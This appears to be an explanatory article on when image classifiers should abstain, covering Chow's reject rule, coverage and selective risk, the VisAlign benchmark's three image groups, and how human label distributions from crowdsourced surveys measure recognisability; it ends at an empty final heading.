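# Should an image classifier abstain on images that humans cannot classify? Methods of abstention and how to score them

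## How a classifier abstains

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. It may sort photographs into cats, dogs and ships, or scanned handwriting into the digits 0 to 9. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable settings. Engineers tune these settings on a collection of labelled images, called the training data, until the program's answers match the labels. A plain classifier returns a class for every image, but engineers can also let it abstain, or refuse, which means returning no class. The idea comes from machines of the 1950s that read the printed numerals on cheques. When such a machine refuses a cheque, the cheque goes to a clerk, which avoids misreading it and moving the wrong amount of money.

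A natural proposal is that a classifier should abstain on images that people cannot recognise and answer on images that people classify easily. This leaves a middle group of images on which people disagree. The standard theory of abstention developed without reference to human performance, and this section introduces its terms first.

### Why a classifier always has an answer

A network with three classes computes three raw scores, one per class, and these can be any numbers. A function called softmax then converts them into something that looks like a set of probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

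output for class k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

Here z_k is the raw score of class k, and n is the number of classes. If cat, dog and ship score 2, 1 and 0, the outputs are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They are all positive and add up to 1. The classifier returns cat, the class with the largest output.

The formula has no output for "none of these". It also depends only on the differences between the scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same outputs as 2, 1 and 0, or −8, −9 and −10. An image that scores badly on every class can therefore produce the same output as a clear photograph of a cat.

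A classifier that always picks the class with the highest score will assign one even to a completely black image, however small the margin. In the closest published test, from *CDMAD*, Lee and Kim (2024) gave a plain white image to classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The ten outputs were nearly even when the training set had equal numbers of images per class, but very uneven when the most common class had a hundred times as many images as the rarest, even though the white image was equally uninformative in both cases.

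Random noise gives similar results. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a digit classifier labelled most of a million images of pure noise as an 8. The top output can also be high on such images. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an average top output of 91% for a digit classifier on one kind of noise in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes synthetic images that were optimised for a high output and unrecognisable to people. A network's median top output was about 88% on these images, compared with about 60% on 50,000 real photographs.

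These networks are old, and the optimised images are a special case. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports a milder pattern. As images move further from the training data, the outputs often drift towards a constant set of values, close to the best guess possible without seeing the image. This fits the white-image result, since that guess spreads probability evenly across the classes after balanced training and unevenly after unbalanced training. Even when the probabilities are spread evenly, the classifier still picks the largest, so it needs an additional part to abstain.

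### The confidence score and the threshold

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) define a selective classifier as an ordinary classifier plus a function that computes a confidence score for each image. The selective classifier returns the class if the score reaches a chosen threshold and abstains otherwise. The simplest confidence score is the largest softmax output, and researchers have proposed many others.

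Two quantities describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of images on which it answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers, so refused images do not count towards it. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write g(x) = 1 if the system answers on image x and g(x) = 0 if it abstains, and ℓ(x) = 1 if the class is wrong and 0 if it is right. With E for the average over all images,

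coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(x) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Take ten images, in order of their confidence scores:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Class returned | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

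With no threshold, the classifier answers on all ten images and gets three wrong, so coverage is 100% and selective risk is 30%. At a threshold of 0.7, it abstains on the last two images and gets two of the remaining eight wrong, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 25%. At 0.9, it answers on five images and gets one wrong, which lowers coverage to 50% and selective risk to 20%. At 0.96, it answers on three images and makes no errors, but it abstains on the other seven, four of which it classified correctly without a threshold.

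Raising the threshold does not always lower selective risk. Moving it from 0.9 to 0.94 removes image 5, a correct answer, but keeps image 4, a wrong answer with a high score, so the risk goes back up to 25%. If the three errors had received the three lowest scores, the classifier could have answered on 70% of the images without a mistake. How well the score separates right answers from wrong ones therefore matters as much as the choice of threshold.

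On real data, giving up some coverage can be worthwhile for the reduction in error. Geifman and El-Yaniv took a CIFAR-10 network that was wrong on about 6.5% of images and set the threshold to keep its error rate below 1% on the images it accepted. On roughly 5,000 test images not used to set the threshold, the network had a selective risk of 0.92% at 79% coverage.

One procedure fixes the tolerable risk and seeks the highest coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also describes the reverse problem, which fixes a minimum coverage and seeks the lowest risk. Neither formulation determines how much risk is tolerable or how much coverage is enough. The oldest approach settles this by assigning a loss to each outcome.

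### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, derived the rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and worked out its consequences in a second paper in 1970. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs d, a number between 0 and 1. Let p be the true probability of the most probable class for a given image. Naming that class is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is 1 − p. Naming any other class can only cost as much or more, because no other class is more probable. Refusing costs d whatever the image shows. Answering is the better course when 1 − p is no greater than d, which gives

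answer if p ≥ 1 − d; otherwise abstain.

The decision on one image doesn't affect the loss on the next, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each image also minimizes the average loss over all of them. With d = 0.1, abstaining incurs a tenth of the loss of an error, and the probability threshold for answering is 0.9. If an image's top class has probability 0.85, answering has an expected loss of 0.15, compared with 0.1 for abstaining, so the classifier abstains. At a probability of 0.95, the expected loss from answering falls to 0.05, so the classifier answers.

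If the scores in the ten-image example were true probabilities, the rule would answer on five images and refuse on five. The total loss would be 1.5, with 1 from the single error and 0.5 from the refusals, compared with 3 for answering every time. A threshold of 0.96 would have reduced the loss on these ten images to 0.7, but only hindsight about image 4 favours that threshold. The rule minimises the average loss over many images, and answering at a probability of 0.95 gives a lower average loss than refusing.

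Several consequences follow directly:

- Every image that clears the bar has a chance of error of at most d, so selective risk cannot exceed d either.
- Images exactly at the bar are right nine times in ten when d = 0.1. Raising the bar slightly therefore gives up about ten answers for each error it prevents, nine of them correct. At d = 0.01 the figure is a hundred.
- With n classes the top probability is never below 1/n. Once d exceeds 1 − 1/n, the classifier should never abstain. For ten digits that point is d = 0.9.

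Chow's first paper allowed each kind of mistake its own cost, because reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of a refusal differ from image to image, and the threshold for refusing changes with it. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubted that anyone could sensibly put numbers on such costs for an autopilot that hands control back to the driver.

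The more serious difficulty is p, because the rule assumes that the true class probabilities are known. For a handwritten mark, the true probability of a 4 is the share of 4s among all the marks from the same source that look exactly like it, and nobody can look that figure up. Chow acknowledged in the 1970 paper, as Agrawala's volume shows, that designers of recognition systems mostly lack complete knowledge of the underlying distributions. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) repeats the point and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the probability estimates contained significant errors. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) rewrites the best refusal rule for a given network in terms of the distance between the network's estimated class probabilities and the true ones,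 so the rule still depends on the true probabilities.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a classifier doesn't need the exact value of p to decide whether to abstain. If d = 0.2, it only needs to know whether p is above 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Softmax outputs don't reliably show even that. The digit classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested had an average top output of 86% on the digits it got wrong. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, likewise describes the largest softmax output as overconfident on ambiguous and unrecognisable images. A practitioner can avoid part of this problem by choosing the threshold on labelled images, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did, because the score then only has to rank images by how likely the classifier is to be right.

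### Three reasons for a likely error

A low p can arise in quite different ways, and a reader of handwritten digits can illustrate them all.

Some images are ambiguous. For example, a hurried mark halfway between a 4 and a 9 could be one writer's 4 or another's 9, and nothing in the image shows which was meant. A million more training digits would let the network estimate the split between 4s and 9s more exactly, but would not change it. Rabanser and Papernot count such cases as irreducible error, along with labelling errors. A second labeller could correct a wrong label but could not resolve the ambiguity. A sharper scan or the rest of the handwritten line might resolve it, because the ambiguity depends on what the classifier receives.

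If a training set includes only two 7s with a bar through the stem, as many Europeans write them, the network may divide its output between 7 and 2 for a neat barred 7, even though the image is clear. The cause is too little training data, and a few hundred more barred 7s would probably fix it. Rabanser and Papernot distinguish this shortage of data from a second limitation, a network too simple to represent the best possible rule, which more data alone would not fix.

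The last picture is a printed letter Q. It is an out-of-distribution image, meaning one of a kind absent from the training data. More digits from the same source would not help, since that source never produces letters. Some out-of-distribution images still have a correct class. A 7 in neon tubing is unlike anything in a set of pen strokes, but it is still a 7. For the Q, every available answer is wrong. Chow's derivation does not cover that case, because it assumes that every mark is one of the listed characters and so their probabilities add up to 1. A classifier that applies the rule to its softmax outputs can therefore answer when it should abstain. When Hendrycks and Gimpel showed printed letters to their digit classifier, the top output averaged 0.92, above the threshold of 0.9 that a refusal cost of 0.1 implies.

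The confidence score does not show which of these causes is present. An output of 0.5 for the top class could come from the halfway mark, the barred 7 or the Q, and a single threshold treats all three alike. In Chow's idealised setting, ambiguity is the only reason to abstain, because the true probabilities are known and every image belongs to a class, whereas a real classifier may abstain, or fail to abstain, for any of the three reasons.

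Chow's rule depends only on the classifier's chance of error, not on whether a person can read the image. Under the rule, a classifier is correct to refuse a barred 7 that any European schoolchild would recognise if the chance of error is high enough. It is also correct to answer on a smudge that nobody can make out if the answer is right 95 times in 100. People have a role only after a refusal, when a clerk inspects the image the classifier has passed over.

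## Images to classify, images to refuse and uncertain images

Chow's rule does not use human judgments about an image. In *VisAlign*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) instead started from those judgments. They assembled test images for ten classes of mammal and sorted them by whether a person would name the animal or decline to.

The dataset has three groups of images. Must-classify images, which the dataset calls Must-Act, are clear and photo-realistic and show exactly one of the ten mammals. Must-abstain images are those that "qualified individuals always abstain from classifying", where a qualified individual is someone with working eyesight who knows the ten mammals. Uncertain images are photographs cropped or corrupted to varying degrees, so some people may recognise the animal and others may not.

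### Ten classes and eight categories

Lee and colleagues set four requirements for such a dataset. Each class must be clearly defined and familiar to ordinary people. The images must cover varied and realistic situations. Each image must have a right answer that is at least reasonable and comes from human perception.

The team needed clearly defined classes, which ruled out several existing sets. CIFAR-10, for example, separates automobiles from trucks, although a dictionary definition of a car (an engine, four wheels, seats for a few people) fits many trucks too. The team turned to biological taxonomy instead, and two zoologists checked the final list: tiger, rhinoceros, camel, giraffe, elephant, zebra, gorilla, kangaroo, bear and human. A classifier under test gives eleven outputs, one for each mammal and one for "abstain".

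Many of the images come from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. The team used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text descriptions, to make the images of animals in unlikely places and animals that do not exist. The drawings and sculptures come from DomainNet and ImageNet-R, two collections that other researchers built for a different purpose.

| Category | Group | Example for the zebra class | Origin | Images |
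|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | must-classify | an ordinary photograph of a zebra | ImageNet, images.cv | 100 |
| 2 | must-classify | a zebra crossing a road | Stable Diffusion | 100 |
| 3 | must-classify | a zebra photograph with faint adversarial noise | Category 1, altered | 100 |
| 4 | must-abstain | a truck | ImageNet and two smaller collections | 100 |
| 5 | must-abstain | a zebra's body with an elephant's head and two of its limbs | Stable Diffusion | 100 |
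| 6 | must-abstain | a donkey | ImageNet | 100 |
| 7 | must-abstain | a picture of a zebra on a piece of clothing | DomainNet, ImageNet-R | 100 |
| 8 | uncertain | a zebra photograph, cropped or blurred as if by frosted glass | ImageNet, altered | 200 |

Each image shows a single object, and the team inspected all of them by hand. They set the minimum of 100 images per category using Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of whether a test has enough questions to be reliable. Computing alpha requires human answers, which the team had only for the uncertain group, so they assumed the result also applied to the other categories. The team relied on their own judgement that people would always answer or always abstain on images in those seven categories, because asking 134 people about every image, as they did for the uncertain ones, would have cost too much.

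### The edge of the must-classify group

Categories 2 and 3 contain images of animals that are easy for people to identify but often hard for classifiers. The text descriptions for Category 2 placed animals on the moon, underwater, inside an office and on top of a bus. A classifier that has learned to associate zebras with grassland may not recognize a zebra in these settings. For Category 3, the team used the fast gradient sign method, which makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker, depending on which change would push a classifier towards a mistake.

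The boundary of this group is not sharp, because stronger noise would eventually hide the zebra, and the image would then belong with the corrupted photographs of Category 8.

Taxonomy gives a firmer boundary, though not always the one people would draw. The kangaroo class includes wallabies, and its members come from four genera. The zebra class covers three species of the genus *Equus* but excludes the donkey, which belongs to the same genus. An image of a wallaby is therefore must-classify and an image of a donkey must-abstain, although the donkey is at least as closely related to the zebra as some wallabies are to the red kangaroo. The survey label was just "Kangaroo", so a careful person who knew the difference might have declined to use it for a wallaby.

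### Reasons to refuse a clear image

The preprint of *VisAlign* describes the three groups as based on the "quantity and clarity of visual information" in an image. That phrase, which the published version drops, does not fit the must-abstain group. A sharp photograph of a donkey has as much visual information as a sharp photograph of a zebra. People recognise the donkey and refuse only because "donkey" is not on the list. If the list had "donkey" in place of "zebra", the same two photographs would switch groups. The same reasoning applies to the truck in Category 4, though a truck is further from the listed classes.

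The hybrids in Category 5 fail for another reason. A person can name both the elephant's head and the zebra's body, and both classes are on the list, but neither applies to the whole creature. It is unclear how much elephant a hybrid needs before "zebra" is no longer the right label. The team made some of these images by gradually blending one animal into another, and if the blend were weak enough, most people would still call the result a zebra.

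In Category 7, the animal is recognisable and on the list, but people refuse a drawn zebra because the task accepts only photo-realistic images. Lee and colleagues adopted this rule to avoid disputes over abstract art, such as whether a box with four sticks underneath and a wavy line at the side counts as an elephant. Crude drawings do raise this difficulty, but detailed paintings rarely do, and the rule excludes them too.

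Whether the rule makes sense depends on what the classifier is for. A camera that counts animals at a waterhole should not count the zebra on a tourist's shirt, but a program that searches picture books for zebras should find every drawing of one.

The 400 must-abstain images combine at least three grounds for refusal: the object's class is not on the list, no single class fits the whole object, or the task excludes that kind of image. The team did not choose any of the four categories on the grounds that people cannot make out what the image shows. Even if a classifier correctly refused all 400, that would not establish whether it should abstain on images that humans cannot classify.

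### Images that people cannot make out

Those images are in the uncertain group. The team made the Category 8 images by cropping photographs or applying one of 15 corruptions, at intensities from 1 to 10. The group's name describes this process better than it describes how people respond to the images. At the lowest intensities nearly everyone may still see the animal, and people have nothing to disagree about when a photograph is completely black. So Lee and colleagues want a classifier to answer on the slightly corrupted images and abstain on the indistinguishable ones.

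A blacked-out photograph of a tiger differs from every image in Categories 4 to 7 in that a person abstains because they can't see what was photographed. The original showed an animal on the class list, so a correct class exists, and a person would name it if the photograph weren't blacked out.

Even within this group, people can abstain for different reasons. Lee and colleagues give the example of a severely darkened image that might look like a tiger, a jaguar or nothing at all. Someone who sees a tiger answers "tiger", but someone who sees a jaguar has to abstain because jaguars are not on the list, and someone who sees only darkness also abstains. The survey offered one option for both kinds of abstention, "None of the 10 mammals, uncertain, or unrecognizable", and the public page for *VisAlign* defines the classifier's eleventh output in the same way. We therefore cannot tell from the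 recorded answers whether someone who abstained recognised an unlisted animal or recognised nothing.

The survey included worked examples in which the correct choice for an image cropped to show only part of a tiger was to abstain. A person who recognized the tiger in such an image could therefore have abstained just to follow the instructions.

People may also waver between two listed animals without ever considering abstaining. Lee and colleagues report that people struggled to tell two or more animals apart on 8.5% of the images in the open test set. Such images are more like the mark halfway between a 4 and a 9 than the black photograph.

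### The same image under another task

Other benchmarks contain many of the same kinds of image but count different behaviour as correct. Researchers who study out-of-distribution images call a drawn zebra or the neon 7 a covariate shift, because only the appearance is new, and a donkey or the letter Q a semantic shift, because the class is new.

The benchmarks disagree most plainly on Category 7. To test whether a classifier can still name an object when it is not shown in a photograph, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, pieces of embroidery and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. This deliberately reversed the instruction of ImageNet's collectors, who had asked for photographs only. A standard network misclassified 7.9% of ordinary images from these classes and 63.9% of the renditions,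 which the paper treats as a weakness to repair. It also points out that people recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs. DomainNet, described in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018), likewise keeps the class of a drawing, using the same 345 categories for six kinds of image, including clip art, paintings and sketches. VisAlign took images for which the right response had been a class and made abstention the right response.

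*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes the same position as ImageNet-R. It divides images of unlisted classes into near and far ones, roughly like VisAlign's donkeys and trucks. In its fuller version, it counts renditions and corrupted photographs as images to classify, however severe the corruption. Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue that flagging such images as unknown departs from human judgement, since a person sorting dogs from cars would not call an altered picture of a dog unknown. Lee and colleagues also appeal to human judgement, but ask for the opposite. Both claims about human judgement can be true, because people follow the rules of the task they are given.

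The choice has a large effect on measured performance. Zhang and colleagues tested how well the largest softmax output separates images of listed classes from images of similar unlisted classes. They measured the chance that a random image from a listed class scores higher than a random image from an unlisted one, so guessing gives 50%. For one ImageNet classifier, the figure was 76% when the images to be classified were all ordinary photographs, and 61% when altered images were added to them, with the same classifier and scores.

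Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, describe a further standard, failure detection, which ignores both the list and the style of the image. An image counts as in-distribution if the classifier gets it right and as out-of-distribution if it does not, so the same photograph can belong to different groups for two classifiers. For a task that lists zebras and omits donkeys, the three standards compare as follows:

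| Image | Lee and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donkey | abstain | abstain | abstain |
| Drawn zebra | abstain | answer | answer if the classifier is right |
| Heavily blurred zebra | follow people's answers | answer | answer if the classifier is right |

They agree only on the donkey, and even unlisted classes cause problems. Yang and colleagues consider a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles. If it has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles, it is unclear whether a cat is a new class or an unfamiliar example of "animal". They also mention violins and violas, which people can hardly tell apart without comparing their sizes side by side. If a task lists only violins, a photograph of a viola is a must-abstain image by the rules, yet most people would confidently answer "violin". VisAlign avoids this problem by choosing mammals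 that are easy to distinguish, so its groups are more clearly separated than those of many real tasks.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) ties novelty rejection to regions with little or no training data. VisAlign's training set consists entirely of ordinary photographs, so a drawn zebra is novel to a classifier trained on it. Adding thousands of labelled drawings could remove the novelty, but VisAlign would still require the classifier to refuse the image.

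### Newer benchmarks that separate the reasons

Several benchmarks from 2026 separate some of the reasons for abstaining that VisAlign merges. They test vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words.

*Dr. No* (2026) uses the MM-UPD test, which has separate sections for questions whose right answer is missing from the options, options that do not suit the question, and questions that do not suit the image. The donkey example belongs in the first section. Under the test's strictest score, a model gets credit only if it both answers correctly when the right option is present and abstains when it is absent, so the score accounts for the fact that whether to abstain on an image depends on the task.

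*Lost in Contrast* (2026) separates a model's inability to recognise something from a lack of information in the image. For photographs of food, it counts abstaining as correct if the model does not rank the dish's correct name first and also fails in ten independent attempts, even if a cook could recognise the dish. For photographs and questions from blind users, it counts abstaining as correct if the image lacks the information needed to answer.

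A model's reason for abstaining can matter as well as the abstention. *RealBirdID* (2026) asks essentially the same question about every photograph, which is what species the bird is, so a model must judge from the image alone whether to abstain. Models that abstained often gave the wrong reason. *HumblePRM* (2026) sorts images into clearly safe, clearly unsafe and ambiguous, and on the ambiguous ones it counts only abstentions that the model attributes to visual ambiguity. A panel of AI models, not people, picked the ambiguous test images.

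*VB* (2026) comes closest to a human standard for abstention. It pairs photographs with questions about what is visible, and the correct label is "visibly true", "visibly false" or, when a careful human cannot decide, "abstain". In one abstain case, the question is whether the correct mailbox is clearly identifiable in a photograph. The headline scores exclude the abstain cases.

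## Measuring what people can and cannot recognise

VisAlign's uncertain images have no right answer apart from the answers people give, so researchers start from the human label distribution, the share of people who gave each answer for an image. If seven out of ten people think a face shows surprise and three think it shows fear, the distribution is 70% surprise and 30% fear.

### From votes to a number

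A common summary of the distribution is its entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and rises as the answers spread out. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, divide it by its largest possible value, so that the result always lies between 0 and 1. With K possible answers and shares p_1 to p_K,

normalised entropy = −[p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + … + p_K log p_K] / log K

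Suppose the survey about the face offered eight emotions. Emotions that nobody chose add nothing to the numerator, so with natural logarithms it is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, or 0.611. Dividing by log 8, which is 2.079, gives a normalised entropy of 0.29. An even split between surprise and fear would give 0.33, and only an even spread over all eight emotions would give 1.

Entropy measures how much people's answers disagree, so it cannot distinguish confusion between classes from a failure to recognise the object. In a survey that lists ten animals and also lets people abstain, an image that half the people call a tiger and half call a bear has a normalised entropy of 0.29. An image that half call a tiger while the other half abstain has the same entropy. The first image is a case of class confusion, meaning that people are unsure which of several classes it shows. The second more likely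 raises a question of recognisability, meaning whether people can make out the object at all.

If everyone abstains on a black photograph, the entropy of their responses is 0, the same as for a clear photograph of a tiger. If the survey has no abstain option, they have to guess, and the entropy may rise close to 1. A survey can therefore measure recognisability only if it lets people abstain and reports how many did.

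### Collections with many answers per image

Most image collections record one label per image. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) describes CIFAR-10H, which records how people's labels were distributed for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. The team recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant sorted 200 images by clicking one of ten labels around the picture, as quickly and accurately as possible but with no time limit. Excluding 14 people who failed attention checks left 511,400 answers, about 51 per image.

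Peterson and colleagues wanted images that people sometimes get wrong, and the photographs in CIFAR-10 measure only 32 by 32 pixels. People still mostly agree on them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that more than 80% of the images score below 0.1 on a measure of uncertainty computed from the votes. But agreement varies widely among the pictures in *Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022), which shows a row of images that CIFAR-10 labels as cats. The share of people who agreed with that label ranges from 100% to 4%, and for four of the pictures the most popular answer was a dog, a frog or a deer. CIFAR-10H had no abstain option, so a vote for "frog" may come from someone who saw a frog or from someone who could not recognise the image and had to choose an answer.

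FER+ applies the same approach to facial expressions in small greyscale photographs. Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, asked ten people to assign each face one of eight emotions. They had first tried stopping as soon as two people agreed, but the labels were poor. Groups of three reached the same label as the majority of all ten on only 46% of images, groups of five on about 67% and groups of seven on more than 80%.

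People can label the same face in FER+ differently without any of them being wrong. Barsoum and colleagues point out that a person can be happily surprised, yet the survey accepted only one emotion per face. The dataset also seems to record abstentions, which their paper does not mention. *A comparative study of emotion recognition methods using facial expressions* (2022) lists two further labels, "Unknown" and "Not a Face", and leaves out every image on which either got the most votes, which discards the faces that people most clearly could not read.

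Schmarje and colleagues brought together ten image datasets, including CIFAR-10H, that have several answers per image. The last column of the table gives the average share of an image's answers that match the most common one.

| Set | What people judged | Classes | Answers per image | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | objects in tiny photographs | 10 | 51 | 95% |
| Plankton | underwater plankton | 10 | 24 | 93% |
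| Turkey | injuries to turkeys | 3 | 15 | 92% |
| TreeVersity, single tags only | plants | 6 | 15 | 89% |
| Mice Bone | collagen fibres in mice | 3 | 15 | 85% |
| Benthic | life on the seafloor | 10 | 5 | 83% |
| Synthetic | coloured circles and ellipses | 6 | 99 | 74% |
| Quality MRI | quality of medical scans | 2 | 100 | 72% |
| TreeVersity, all tags | plants | 6 | 35 | 67% |
| Pig | injuries to pigs' tails | 4 | 7 | 65% |

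These percentages cannot be used to rank the tasks by difficulty. Agreement cannot fall below 50% when there are two classes, and it comes out too high when each image has very few answers, since a single answer always agrees with itself. The two TreeVersity rows differ largely because of how the researchers processed the answers. Both rows come from the same project, in which volunteers could attach several tags to a plant. Agreement is 89% when only the cases in which a person chose exactly one tag are kept, and 67% when all cases are kept.

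### The VisAlign survey

Lee and colleagues criticise earlier collections for dividing people's answers only among the classes, leaving out abstention. In their own survey, also on Mechanical Turk, they added abstaining as an eleventh answer and told people to name an animal only if they were certain.

Each worker saw 35 images. Ten were distractors, which showed unlisted things such as trucks and cups, corrupted to varying degrees. Without them, workers might have assumed that every dark picture showed one of the ten mammals. The team discarded all the answers of anyone who called a clear distractor a mammal.

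The team surveyed 134 people per image and measured their consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa between workers was 0.80. If chance agreement were 50%, for example, two workers would give the same answer 90% of the time. This kappa is high for images chosen for their uncertainty, and it suggests that people largely agree on many of them, either on the animal or on abstaining. Workers saw some images twice, and kappa between a worker's two answers was 0.91.

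People were torn between animals on only 17 of the 200 uncertain images (8.5%) in the open test set. On the other 183, where people disagreed, they mainly split between one animal and abstaining. VisAlign therefore provides a good deal of evidence about recognisability but very little about class confusion. CIFAR-10H has the opposite limitation, because its format records every kind of uncertainty as a choice between classes.

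### How precise 134 answers are

Lee and colleagues chose 134 people so that each measured share would lie within five percentage points of the true share, with 95% confidence. They used a standard formula from survey sampling,

n = 4p(1 − p)/e² + 1

where n is the number of people, p the true share and e the acceptable error. Nobody knows p in advance, so they set it to 1/11, the share each answer would get if people spread evenly over all eleven. The formula then gives 133.2, which rounds up to 134.

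This is an optimistic choice. The product p(1 − p) is about 0.08 at p = 1/11 but rises to 0.25 at p = 1/2. If half the population would say "tiger" and half would abstain, 134 answers give a margin of about 8.7 points, and a margin of five points takes about 400 people. The same formula gives rough margins for the other collections:

| Answers per image | Margin at a true share of 1/11 | Margin at a true share of 1/2 |
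|---|---|---|
| 10 (FER+) | 19 points | 33 points |
| 51 (CIFAR-10H) | 8 points | 14 points |
| 134 (VisAlign) | 5 points | 8.7 points |
| 401 | 3 points | 5 points |

VisAlign's claimed five-point margin of error holds only for images on which people nearly agree, where the share naming the animal is below about 9% or above about 91%. The margin is larger for images that divide people, which are the ones that make a survey necessary. If 50% of the 134 people name the animal, the true share could be anywhere from 42% to 58%.

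Collecting more answers would not remove every error. The formula assumes a random sample of the people whose judgement matters, but VisAlign's participants were Mechanical Turk workers, 71% of them in the United States and 13% in India.

### Disagreement, doubt and carelessness

If each person answers only once, researchers can't tell why the answers to an image are split. Suppose half the answers to a dark image are "tiger" and half are abstentions. Half the people may be sure they see a tiger while the rest are sure they see nothing. Everyone may instead have the same faint impression of stripes and pick one answer or the other almost at random. Or some people may have clicked without looking.

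Asking the same person to label an image twice helps to separate that person's doubt from disagreement between people. In VisAlign, kappa was 0.09 below perfect agreement for two answers from the same worker and 0.20 below for answers from different workers. If the repeated images were as hard as the others, nearly half of the disagreement between workers comes from individual workers being inconsistent. The real proportion may be higher, because some workers probably remembered their first answer.

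Careless answers need a different check. CIFAR-10H showed participants an obvious image after every 20 trials and excluded anyone who got fewer than 75% of these right. VisAlign's distractors catch workers who name animals at random. They would not catch a worker who chose the eleventh answer, abstaining, for all 35 images, because that is the correct response to every clear distractor. The repeated images would not catch that worker either, since the answers would match. Lee and colleagues paid five cents for the whole batch, which gave workers little reason to take their time. Any workers who always abstained would make the images look less recognisable than they are.

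Even a low rate of accidental clicks makes unanimity much less common when many people judge each image. Singh and Pakrashi found that people were unanimous on only 35.7% of CIFAR-10H images. If each of 51 people clicked the wrong label by accident 2% of the time, they would be unanimous on about the same share of perfectly clear images (0.98 to the power of 51, or about 36%). A lack of unanimity is therefore weak evidence that an image is ambiguous, and the size of the minority is better evidence. In FER+, people were unanimous on 28% of the test images. Ten people would each have to slip about 12% of the time to produce that figure, so much of the disagreement is probably real.

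Schmarje and colleagues make a similar distinction between noisy labels, which come from mistakes, and ambiguous ones, which come from subjective interpretation, vague instructions or poor images. A majority vote can correct mistakes, but it hides ambiguity. They use the two words interchangeably because they often do not know the cause.

### How the question changes the answer

CIFAR-10H required every participant to give a label, while VisAlign asked people to name an animal only if they were certain. A dispute over one set of synthetic images shows how much the format of the question can change the results.

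In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed people 48 of the supposedly unrecognisable images that fooled a network in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, and asked which label the network had given each one. When the options were the network's label and a random alternative, people picked the network's label 74% of the time. In a later version, people saw all 48 labels and were asked only "What is this?" Zhou and Firestone reported that 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

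Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected to that way of counting. With 48 labels, a participant who matched the machine on two images out of 48 already counted as agreeing with it. By their calculation, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have passed the same test. They reported the average share of images on which people chose the machine's label, and ran new experiments on ten of the images with four labels to choose from:

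| Choice offered | Average agreement with the machine | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| the machine's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| the machine's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10% | 2% |
| four labels, the other three random | 50% | 25% |
| four labels, the other three plausible | 28.5% | 25% |

The last two rows use the same ten images. The network classified one of them, which contains a bright orange curve, as a volcano. "Volcano" is easy to guess when the alternatives are random labels. When the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can also contain a bright orange curve, the advantage mostly disappeared. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people were making educated guesses from features such as colour. But a few of the images were easy, including one that plainly looked like a chain-link fence.

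The two teams disagree less about recognition than their titles suggest. The published version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* accepts that people probably could not have named most of the objects without some idea of the options. It compares the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. None of these experiments allowed people to abstain, and the images had no true class, so the percentages measure how well people can guess a machine's answer. The results still show that people who fail to recognise an image can choose well above chance from a short list, so a claim that humans cannot classify an image is incomplete unless it specifies the answers they could choose from.

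### Where recognition ends

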